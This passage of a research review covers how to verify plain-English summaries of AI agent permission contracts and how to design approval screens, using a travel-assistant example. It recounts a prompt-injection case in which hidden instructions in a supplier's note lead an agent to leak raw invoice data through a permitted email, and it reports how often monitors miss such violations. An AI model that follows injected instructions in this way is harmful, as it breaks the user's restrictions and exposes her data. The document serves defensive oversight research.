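and could return paid = 310 and owed = 570, which is the hotel bill. If no such run existed, this part of the summary would hide nothing.

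But somebody has to translate the summary into logic first, and the vocabulary has to include "owed". If the provider's system records only payments, a translator will turn "spend" into "paid". The solver will look for a run in which paid is both at most 500 and more than 500, find none, and the summary will pass. Like the contract, the check then misses the hotel bill because it counts only payments.

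### How PolicySummarizer checks a description

PolicySummarizer avoids English altogether. It describes the files that a cloud policy makes accessible, in five steps:

1. It translates the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. From the formula it builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads a file name character by character and accepts it if the policy allows access.
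3. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, which is exact but often very long.
4. A language model writes a shorter expression.
5. The tool calculates the overlap between the short and the exact expression. If this reaches a threshold that the user has set, it shows the short one. Otherwise it falls back on the exact one.

The language model cannot change what the policy allows, and the tool measures how far the model's version departs from it. In the 2025 account, the models kept making mistakes in complicated expressions, so the tool gave them a sample of permitted file names to generalise from. In later tests, Vatsa and colleagues found that models did better when they simplified the exact expression. On Amazon policies, the average overlap was 0.91, compared with 0.72 from samples.

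An average can hide complete failures, though. In one set of 340 descriptions of how two policies differed, the mean overlap with the right answer was 0.894, but while 298 descriptions were perfect, 25 had no overlap at all. Vatsa and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a score of 1.0 for reviews in which mistakes would be serious, and treating lower scores only as guidance. Even a score of 1.0 covers only names up to a certain length, 100 characters for Amazon policies. The descriptions also leave out who may have access and under what conditions, although the method could include both.

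The fallback suits an engineer, who can work through a long expression if she has to. A traveller learns nothing from such an expression, so an approval screen would need a different fallback, such as a summary that a person has written and checked.

### From English back to rules

A summary for the traveller has to be in English, so checking it requires comparing English with logic. One method is a round trip, in which a language model explains a set of rules in English and then rebuilds the rules from that explanation alone. A solver then checks whether the rebuilt rules are equivalent to the originals.

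Vatsa and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 580 Amazon policies. All but one of the models that reason before answering rebuilt an equivalent policy in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, and the exception did so in 36.0%. Other models did so in 15.4% to 45.8%. The best was Grok 3. The paper also names a "Claude" without giving a version.

For every reasoning model, the explanations of the original and rebuilt policies scored at least 90.7% on a measure of textual similarity, even for the model that usually got the policy wrong. Comparing the wording of two descriptions is therefore a poor way to check whether they permit the same things. Grok 3 also correctly predicted the outcome of only 67.9% of sample requests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A model may translate rules accurately without working out what they allow, and a summary needs to say what they allow.

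*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule from English into logic, back into English, and into logic again. The first and second formulas matched in 44.7% to 66.2% of cases, depending on the model and the body of law. When a model then worked out which translation had gone wrong and redid it, the share rose to as much as 94.7%.

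A match still doesn't prove that the formula is faithful. When a separate model compared the original English with the English translated back from the formula, about 16% of the rules that matched seemed to have changed meaning, compared with 28% of those that didn't. These figures are rough because the separate model also makes mistakes. The test can miss an error in the first translation. Suppose the traveller asks that the assistant never email her files except to her employer, and the first translation drops the exception. The formula forbids all attachments, the new English sentence describes that formula correctly, and the second formula is identical to the first. The solver reports a match, even though the formula would stop the assistant from sending receipts to her employer.

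Exceptions were also among the rules none of the repair methods could fix. The back-translation sometimes turned an exception into a positive statement, and the next translation then gave it the opposite meaning.

Vatsa and colleagues told their models to write explanations complete enough for someone to rebuild the policy. But a good summary leaves out most of the detail, so it will usually fail a round trip, and someone then has to decide whether the missing details matter.

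*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) makes the comparison in English instead. Its system turns sentences from documents such as the requirements for a hospital record system into access rules, then uses a fixed template to write each rule as an English sentence. A language model judges whether the original sentence states that rule. The system made errors on 31 of 714 sentences. The check sent 10.5% of all sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. Older tests checked only that the rules were well formed. They had caught just 9.2% of errors that researchers planted, such as access to a whole patient record where the text allowed only the patient's identifier.

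Rules can still change meaning after the check. The software that enforces them cannot test conditions such as "before registration closes", so the ordinary export dropped these conditions, leaving 98 of 715 permissions broader than the written policy. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that withholds such permissions and leaves the application to test the conditions. A provider should compare its summary with the rules that the software enforces, because an earlier draft may contain conditions that those rules lack.

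### Blind restatement

A reader who knows what a formula is supposed to mean may see that meaning in it even if it isn't there. Midspiral's tool claimcheck, released in February 2026, is meant to prevent this. The announcement, *New open tool* (fernanda, 2026), points out that proving a guarantee is a separate task from making sure it is the one people wanted.

The software package listing site Socket describes the method on its *claimcheck* page. One language model restates a formal claim in English without seeing the requirement that the claim should express. Another model compares the restatement with the requirement and marks the claim as confirmed or disputed. If the requirement were "The assistant never spends more than $500", the first model would restate the budget clause as something like "Payments through the payment tool never total more than $500". The comparison would reveal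 that the clause covers only payments made through the tool, as long as the first model had the definition of "paid".

The developers tested three versions on 36 pairs of requirements and claims. They had deliberately made the claim wrong in eight pairs, for instance by weakening it or making it trivially true.

| Version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate models, blind restatement | 104 of 108, over three runs (96.3%) |
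| One model, with instructions to restate before comparing | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| General coding agent that sees everything at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

The gap supports blind restatement, although the test is small and comes from the tool's own developers. A program that confirmed every claim would have been right in 28 of the 36 cases, or 77.8%, so the coding agent did worse than no check. The totals also don't show how many wrong claims were confirmed. If all four of the best version's mistakes were of this kind, it missed four of 24, or one in six.

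A later tool, described on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, adds a third verdict for English promises with no corresponding formal statement. "Your assistant will find you a good hotel" would get this verdict, because no clause of the travel contract concerns hotel quality.

### Agreement between two translations

If two people separately translate a sentence into logic and arrive at equivalent formulas, they probably understood it the same way. Repeated attempts by a language model are weaker evidence, because the attempts often share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small programming task for which 30 attempts produced the correct specification five times and one particular wrong specification eight times. A vote would have chosen the wrong one. That specification accepted every correct answer,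 but it also contained a hidden permission that let a program report that no answer existed when one did.

To remedy this, Dai and colleagues make the model express the task in two artificial languages built from fragments of its earlier attempts. Both languages can express those attempts, but their formulas have different structures, so the model cannot simply repeat itself in new words. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. They compared it with voting and round trips on two sets of programming tasks, using two small models, one of them in two modes. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in their tests and rejected the outputs of every faulty program they tried.

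| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, lowest to highest result | Easier tasks with an accepted specification | Harder tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 11–76% | 65% | 52% |
| Vote | 28–70% | 73% | 49% |
| Two languages | 50–81% | 30% | 9% |

Agreement between the two languages was the best evidence of the three, but up to half of the specifications accepted this way were still wrong, and most tasks ended without an accepted specification. Larger models would probably do better. The two translations were also far from independent. On the easier tasks, when both were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% for two attempts in one language.

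Disagreement between attempts can also be useful. One task was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. The task description didn't mention the case in which the second word is empty. For that case, eight of ten attempts in one language gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". Either set alone would have looked like a near consensus. Comparing them showed that the description had left the case open, but not which answer was right.

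### A wish that nobody stated

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, explain why no calculation can answer such a question. They define a program as correct if the user would accept it, and only the user knows which programs she would accept. Someone who asks a computer to create a file at a certain place may have firm views on its contents, its owner and who may read it, even though she mentioned none of these. A specification based on her request will usually allow programs that she would reject.

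Suppose two travellers both type "Keep my trip under $500". One means the whole cost, including the hotel, while the other means everything except the hotel, which her employer pays for. An automatic check given only that sentence must return the same answer for both, which will be wrong for one of them. A better model could infer from their earlier emails who pays for hotels, but it could still be wrong.

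The remedy is to ask the user what she wants, preferably about a concrete case. *Intent Formalization* describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which their results differ, and asks the user which result she wants. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. But it asks only about cases where the candidates differ. If every draft of the travel contract counted only payments through the tool, the drafts would all treat the hotel bill the same way, and this method would never ask the user about it.

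Councilman and colleagues instead show the user a formal query in language close to ordinary English and ask her to confirm it. On 21 tasks for managing computers, their system verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the system checks programs against the query, but not whether the user understood the query she confirmed.

### Who writes the summary

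The provider usually chooses the wording, and it benefits when people approve. Suppose it drafts ten summaries, each omitting a different two of 100 permitted actions, shows them to different groups of customers and keeps the one that most people accept. That may well be the summary that leaves out the hotel bill. All ten have an overlap of 0.98, so a rule requiring at least 0.95 would allow any of them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because choosing by approval rate favours summaries that omit what people dislike.

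App stores already rely on short summaries written by interested parties. Apple has shown privacy labels for apps since 2020, and developers fill them in themselves. A developer who doesn't know what an advertising component collects can give a false answer in good faith. An agent contract is easier to audit than an app's use of data if the company publishes both the contract and its summary, because anyone with the right software could then search for hidden permissions. Checking a privacy label requires observing what the app sends, and this may not reveal what happens to the data afterwards.

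A seal from an outside company helps only if that company does the checking. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping its promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases. Websites paid for these seals, so a strict reviewer risked losing customers. A seal on an agent contract would have the same weakness and would go out of date whenever the provider added a tool.

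The word "verified" creates a similar problem even if the provider uses it honestly. For the travel assistant, it could refer to any of four claims:

| Claim | Who or what could establish it |
|---|---|
| The checker blocks every call that breaks a clause. | A mathematical proof |
| Every action passes through the checker. | Someone who inspects the system |
| The English summary matches the clauses. | The checks described above, in part |
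| The contract is what the traveller wants. | Only the traveller |

A "Verified" badge beside the fifteen-word summary would probably refer to the proof about the checker, but the traveller would naturally apply it to the summary, which is false. Even people who understand this distinction can leave it out of their advertising. The announcement of claimcheck explains that a proved guarantee may differ from the one people wanted, then promotes another of the developers' products with the words "Claude writes code correctly — guaranteed."

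Measuring how much the word "verified" itself raises trust would take an experiment that shows people the same summary with and without the word. The nearest evidence is Kaufman and colleagues' finding that incomplete comments made programmers more confident and less accurate, but nobody had told those programmers that the comments were verified.

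## What should an approval screen show?

Even an accurate summary of the travel contract cannot settle every doubtful case in advance, so the assistant sometimes has to stop and ask the traveller to approve a single action. Whether she should approve it may depend on something that happened ten steps earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a conventional prompt gives no sign that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

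Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, which anyone can see in the request itself.

### A ledger of consequences

Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It has four parts:

- The user's original restriction, word for word.
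- The exact pending action, with the tool, file and recipient. These come from a separate recorder, not from the agent's own description, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
- The combined consequence of this action and the earlier steps. In the example, the screen explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.
- Links from that statement to the recorded events behind it. If evidence is missing, the screen shows the gap.

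The screen describes the effect but does not call it a violation, so the user still has to compare it with her restriction.

To produce the statement, software keeps a family tree for every file. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is the set of sources. The rule is deliberately cautious, because a file keeps a source even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the predicted effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the record is incomplete.

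### How much the ledger helped

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third, a full log, also included the user's restriction and every earlier event in chronological order. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests involving email, documents or purchases, and should have refused six.

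| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate approvals, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log lowered the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt, and the ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points. The ledger's additional effect is uncertain. After adjustment for task type and similar factors, it was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per screen, a few careless volunteers could have produced the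 difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

People using the ledger also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than people using the log, though this difference could easily be due to chance. They decided about five seconds faster, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. So the ledger probably saves people some of the work of piecing a history together, and it may also help them decide better.

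The one-sentence explanation did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before reaching an attachment. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most users will meet. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and the error rates stay the same. Users of the conventional prompt would approve 5.5 unsafe actions and wrongly refuse about 83 acceptable ones. Users of the ledger would approve only 2.4 unsafe actions, but they would wrongly refuse about 140 acceptable ones and spend almost five hours longer deciding. Real users would probably become less suspicious if unsafe requests were rare, so they would refuse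 fewer actions, both acceptable and unsafe. Still, nobody should have to read a screen this detailed for every routine action.

### When the ledger itself is wrong

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but in real use the monitor has to find the consequence first. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 scripted violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown. It recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 of 80 when the recorder missed some events. If the mail tool doesn't report what it reads, for example, the traveller could get a reassuring statement that omits the one fact she needed. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice a wrong statement, and the researchers say that study is a necessary next step.

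The monitor can also work without a person. When it blocked every action it marked as a violation or unknown, two small language models carried out unauthorised actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When records were incomplete, blocking unknown cases caused a larger loss, cutting the completion rate to 76.7%.

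Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest sending the unknown cases to a person. This makes sense if she knows something that isn't in the record, for instance that she emailed the same figures to the auditor last month. Otherwise she has to guess from the same incomplete evidence.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A better-organised screen can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

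In the first study, participants had the ordinary log of the agent's steps, with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent did not find the child's price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so this is only weak evidence for the ranking. Participants who missed a mistake often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The traveller could make the same error with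 "search flights, compare prices, book the cheapest", which is a sensible plan even if the assistant has the wrong week.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click through to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary log.

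| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People located errors faster, but the interval for this effect includes zero. Accuracy barely changed. Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but its interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero.

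The green ticks may be the cause. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's log, so they also ticked requirements that the log wrongly listed as met. Users of the ledger, whose evidence came from an independent recorder, were if anything better at judging their own answers than users of the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the recorder caused this difference, but an approval screen should at least not put a tick beside something that only the agent has claimed.

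The list of assumptions was popular, and some participants used it to find mistakes. Others disagreed with an assumption and wanted to change it, and an approval screen could let them do so.

### Other features and what they cost

Showing examples of what a contract allows and forbids should counter the acceptance bias that Siu and colleagues found, because people fail to imagine the bad outcomes a contract permits, and an example can show them one. But readers may assume that the contract blocks everything the examples leave out.

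After an update, a screen could show only what has changed since the last approval. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for this when the agent revised its plan. The screen should list every change in what the assistant can do, including those that leave the contract's wording unchanged. A series of small changes can add up to a contract that nobody would have accepted all at once, so the traveller should occasionally see the whole contract again.

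In an active choice, the screen preselects nothing. Most people leave a ticked box as it is, as Firefox's users did, so a preselected answer is weak evidence of what they want. More options can also help. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button beside "Approve" and "Reject". Modifying an action takes the user some effort, and the checker then has to examine the new version.

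Short delays have weaker support. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies in which an extra click or a disclaimer slowed people down at critical points and may have made them rely less on AI. But people don't necessarily decide more carefully when they decide more slowly, and the ledger's users were faster than the log's users and did at least as well. A five-second lock on the "Approve" button would mostly annoy someone who has already read the screen, so it should be used, if at all, only for actions that she can't undo.

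Vance and colleagues showed that people habituate more slowly to warnings whose appearance varies. But the variation also makes the amount and the recipient slower to find, and a fake prompt harder to recognise. A designer could vary the frame but keep the important facts in the same place.

Some designers make people answer a question before they can accept an AI's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of its plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

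Ghosh and colleagues' results give little reason to put a question about assumptions on an approval screen. They conclude that this question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. It was more effective than the what-if question, but people who answered it did not accept significantly fewer faulty plans than people who answered no question. Two analyses of the accuracy of their feedback also conflict. Their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups, but in a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower than without a question. Participants' opinions are not a reliable basis for choosing a question, since they rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful and it did not measurably improve their accuracy.

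The Magentic-UI participants also asked for a short overview with more detail behind a click. This works for evidence that a suspicious reader may want to check. But exceptions, such as the hotel bill, have to be in the overview, because hardly anyone will click, just as hardly any software shoppers opened the licence.

An expiry date limits the harm a forgotten permission can do. If permissions expire too often, though, the user will soon renew them without reading. For permissions given for a trip, the end of the trip is a natural expiry date. The user also needs a visible button for withdrawing permission. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that learn from the user's answers but give her no way to prevent or reverse this learning. They also cite a survey of 18 web agents in which the controls for withdrawal were sometimes missing or deceptive.

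### When to interrupt

Every feature so far works better if the user sees few prompts. A rough rule can help a provider choose them. Let p be the probability that the traveller would refuse an action if she understood it, c the probability that she notices the problem on the screen, L the loss that she could not undo, and k the cost of asking. The assistant should ask if

p × c × L > k

Suppose that reading a prompt takes 33 seconds, as with the ledger, and that her time is worth $20 an hour. Asking then costs about 18 cents. Let c be 0.75, close to the ledger's result. The other figures are guesses for illustration:

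| Action | p | L | p × c × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | 1 in 50 | $2 | $0.03 | No |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | 1 in 50 | $310 | $4.65 | Yes |
| Email her passport number to a new address | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | $1.50 | Yes |

The cost of asking is higher than this, because people also refuse actions they should accept. If she wrongly refuses one acceptable action in seven, as users of the ledger did, and each mistake costs her $5 in time or higher fares, k rises to about 90 cents, which doesn't change the answers in the table. Each prompt also makes her a little less attentive to the next one, so a provider should leave out cases that barely pass the test.

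Saving time is a different aim and leads to different prompts. *When Should Users Check?* describes a model that places checks to minimise the time a task is likely to take, including finding and redoing faulty steps. In the experiment, checks along the way cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. The model always includes a final check, but this comes after the last action, when the assistant may already have bought the ticket. The researchers leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

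Designers often recommend colours to show how easily the user could undo an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes green, yellow and red, and Salerno and colleagues also want tools to make reversibility clearer. But nobody can unsend an email, so a colour that depends only on reversibility would be red even for an email asking a hotel a harmless question. The colour should also reflect how much the user could lose. A green signal may reassure people too much, as the green ticks may have done.

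The provider can sort most actions without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user always allow Claude to read her calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Agents can also ask on their own initiative. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These check-ins help when a request is ambiguous, but they don't protect against hidden instructions, because an agent that follows them may not ask. The checking software therefore has to enforce the most important pauses.

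### A new screen for the travel assistant

Here is how the provider could present the three clauses before the assistant starts work:

An approval screen should show the user's request, the assistant's limits, what those limits depend on, and the user's choices. Suppose a user planning a trip to Lisbon from 3 to 7 May writes, "Book my trip and keep it under $500." The screen should explain that the assistant can pay up to $500 through the payment tool, but that bills the user pays directly don't count towards this limit. After buying a $310 flight, the assistant couldn't prepay a $260 hotel room, but it could reserve the room for payment at check-in, bringing the trip to $570. The screen should also explain that the assistant can attach files only to emails to the user's employer, sister and travel agent, but can type anything from those files into an email to anyone. For example, it couldn't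 send a passport scan to a new hotel as an attachment, but it could type the passport number into the email. It can't use the delete function, though it can hide messages or mark them as spam. The screen should say that these limits depend on the assistant having no other way into the user's accounts and on the payment tool reporting the right amounts, and that the company has checked both conditions but nobody outside it has. It should let the user accept these limits, choose narrower ones, or have the assistant only search for options that the user then books. Under the narrower limits, bills due later also count towards the $500, and the assistant must ask before emailing a new address and can't hide messages or mark them as spam. The screen should also state that permission ends on 8 May and that "Stop" blocks the assistant's next action but can't undo a purchase.

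The traveller's own words come first so that she can compare them with what follows. Here they conflict with the contract, since she asked for a trip under $500 and the first option allows one for $570. The provider cannot tell from her sentence whether she meant to include the hotel, so she has to choose.

Each borderline case pairs something the contract blocks with something similar that it allows. "Bills you pay yourself do not count" is accurate but abstract, and a reader may not connect it with her hotel. The pair shows her where the limit is and what she could lose as a result. Both cases are among the five she should be able to predict, and they are the two most likely to lose her money or compromise her privacy. The spam filter would be a good third case, but each added case makes the others easier to skip.

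The narrower option keeps the original clauses and adds three:

G (owed ≤ 500)

G (Call(send) → (recipients ⊆ Listed ∨ confirmed))

G ¬Call(hide)

As before, "owed" includes bills that are due later. The sign ∨ means "or", "confirmed" means that the traveller has approved this particular email, and "hide" covers both the filter and the spam function. These clauses only add restrictions, so the narrower contract cannot permit anything that the wider one forbids. After the $310 flight, the assistant has to find a room for $190 or less. The option also assumes that the booking tool reports the full price of the room, and the provider should show this assumption if she selects the option. A city tax that the hotel adds at the desk could still take the trip over $500.

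The "Search only" option gives her a real way to refuse, because she can still get her trip. No option is preselected. The screen names who has checked the assumptions instead of showing a "Verified" badge or green ticks.

If she picks the narrower limits, she will see a prompt when the assistant wants to write to a hotel that is not on her list:

> **You chose:** ask before emailing a new address.
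>
> **Next action:** send an email to Hotel Aurora, which is not on your list.
>
> **What this would do:** give the hotel your passport number, which the assistant copied from passport.pdf at step 4. You cannot take the email back.
>
> **Evidence:** step 4 (file read), step 7 (hotel asks for the number), step 9 (draft email)
>
> Send once · Edit the email · Do not send · Do not use this hotel
>
> The assistant will wait for your answer.

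Hotels often ask for passport details, so the prompt shows the consequence and lets her decide. The prompt follows the ledger, except that its last two buttons separate refusing one email from rejecting the hotel, a distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend. Waiting for her answer is safer than carrying on, but she may lose the room if she is asleep.

The cautious rule for tracing sources could trigger needless warnings here. Once the assistant has read the passport scan, the scan may count as a source of every later email, including one that only asks about breakfast. The traveller would soon learn to ignore the warning unless the software checked the text of each email for the passport number itself.

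Nobody has tested either screen as a whole, and some of their parts have stronger evidence than others. In this table, "untested" means that no experiment described so far tried the feature with people approving an agent's contract or action.

| Choice | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | Tested only as part of the full log and the ledger | Her words may be ambiguous |
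| Paired borderline cases | Untested | The provider picks the cases |
| Assumptions on the first layer | Popular in small studies, with no clear gain in accuracy | More to read |
| Narrower alternative, nothing preselected | Untested; cookie studies show that the choice of options affects answers | A provider could add a bad option to make its favourite look moderate |
| Combined consequence in the prompt | Promising but uncertain result with 80 volunteers | A wrong statement may mislead |
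| Separate buttons for an action and an approach | Untested; based on interviews and a survey | More buttons to understand |
| End date and "Stop" button | Untested | Renewals can become routine |
| Waiting for an answer | Untested | Missed fares and rooms |

The paired cases are the most important untested choice, because the rest of the first screen still requires the traveller to work out consequences from rules, which most people do badly. The cases could also backfire, because someone who has just read two frank warnings may trust the provider more and examine the other clauses less.

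## How can one test whether approval is informed?

Only an experiment can show whether the paired cases on the new screen help or backfire. The easiest things to count in such an experiment are poor evidence of understanding.

### Clicks, seconds and ratings

A click shows that someone approved, but not what she thought she was approving. Reading time is only slightly better evidence. A very short time rules out understanding, since nobody can read a 100-word contract in one second, but a long time doesn't show that she understood. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who explored the evidence without an AI recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, and people who got a bare recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

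Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of understanding. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people used medicine leaflets with or without a section of headlines at the top. People liked the headlines, but the headlines did not help them find or understand information.

People's reports of their own understanding are weak evidence too. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, 275 adults in Romania read about a medical procedure, answered eight questions and rated how well they had understood. The average rating was 4.22 out of 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the test scores, so they accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in scores (0.35² ≈ 0.12). People willing to sign the form had not understood it measurably better than people who were not.

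### Asking people to predict

If informed approval means being able to predict what a contract allows, the most direct test is to describe new cases and ask what the assistant could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of question for medicines sold without a prescription. One sample question in the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives a child's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons he should get. The guidance also recommends following a yes-or-no question with an open one, because half of all guesses are right. The traveller might get this pair:

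- Could the assistant reserve a hire car if you pay for it at the desk?
- Why do you say that?

If she answers "yes, because hire cars are cheap", she is right by luck.

Testing whether she knows the assumptions requires a separate question, such as "The assistant finds your card number in an old email and types it into an airline's website. Would the $500 limit stop the payment?" The correct answer is no, because the payment bypasses the checked tools.

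Another test is whether people's decisions change when a material term changes, meaning one that could affect their choice. A provider could show half of its test users a contract whose spending limit for a trip includes the hotel bill, and the other half a contract whose limit excludes it. If 90% of each group approve, people may have missed the difference or may not mind it. To tell which, the provider can ask users a week before the test, among other questions, whether a spending limit for a trip would have to include the hotel.

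Suppose 40 of 200 people say that it would, and all 200 then approve the contract that leaves the hotel out. The decision fits what 160 of them (80%) wanted, but none of the 40 who should have refused did so. For consent, the success rate among those 40 matters more than the rate among all 200. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes the same choice of denominator for medicines, where researchers may care most about the people for whom a drug is dangerous. The FDA also lets researchers count an apparently wrong choice as right if the person gives a good reason of a kind the researchers defined in advance. For example, one of the 40 might approve because her employer has since agreed to pay for the hotel.

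### Knowing when one is unsure

A traveller who knows that she is unsure can ask a question or choose narrower limits, so a test should also record confidence. The Brier score compares the probability f that a person gives to her answer being right with the outcome o, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Suppose the traveller answers the five cases from the working standard like this:

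| Case | Her answer | Confidence | Correct? | (f − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $60 after $460 | Blocked | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Reserve a $260 room, payable at check-in | Blocked | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Attach the itinerary for an unlisted address | Blocked | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Type a passport number into an email | Blocked | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Create a filter that hides messages | Allowed | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

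Her score is 1.63 / 5, or about 0.33, where 0 is perfect. This is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying "50%". She was right in 60% of the cases, so if she had given the same answers with 60% confidence each time, she would have scored 0.24.

The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. In the ledger experiment, Hossain and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.164 for the full log and 0.143 for the ledger, and conclude that people using the ledger were better calibrated. But those people also made more correct decisions, 80.8% against 77.5%. If everyone had stated their group's accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.174 and 0.155, a gap almost as large as the reported one. So most of the improvement may come from better decisions rather than better calibration. It is clearer to report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, as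 Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

When the agent later asks people to approve single actions, researchers need to measure how often people approve unsafe actions and how often they approve legitimate ones. If researchers measured only unsafe approvals, a screen that frightened everyone into refusing every request would get a perfect score. Even with both rates, it can be hard to tell whether people have become better at distinguishing unsafe requests from legitimate ones or only more likely to refuse.

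Signal detection theory separates the two. Researchers already use it to score a phishing test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024), and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the human monitoring of AI systems in the same way. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that people refuse, and F the share of legitimate requests that they refuse. Then, in the form that Benk and Miller use:

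d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who refuses unsafe and legitimate requests equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, falls as she becomes more willing to refuse requests of either kind.

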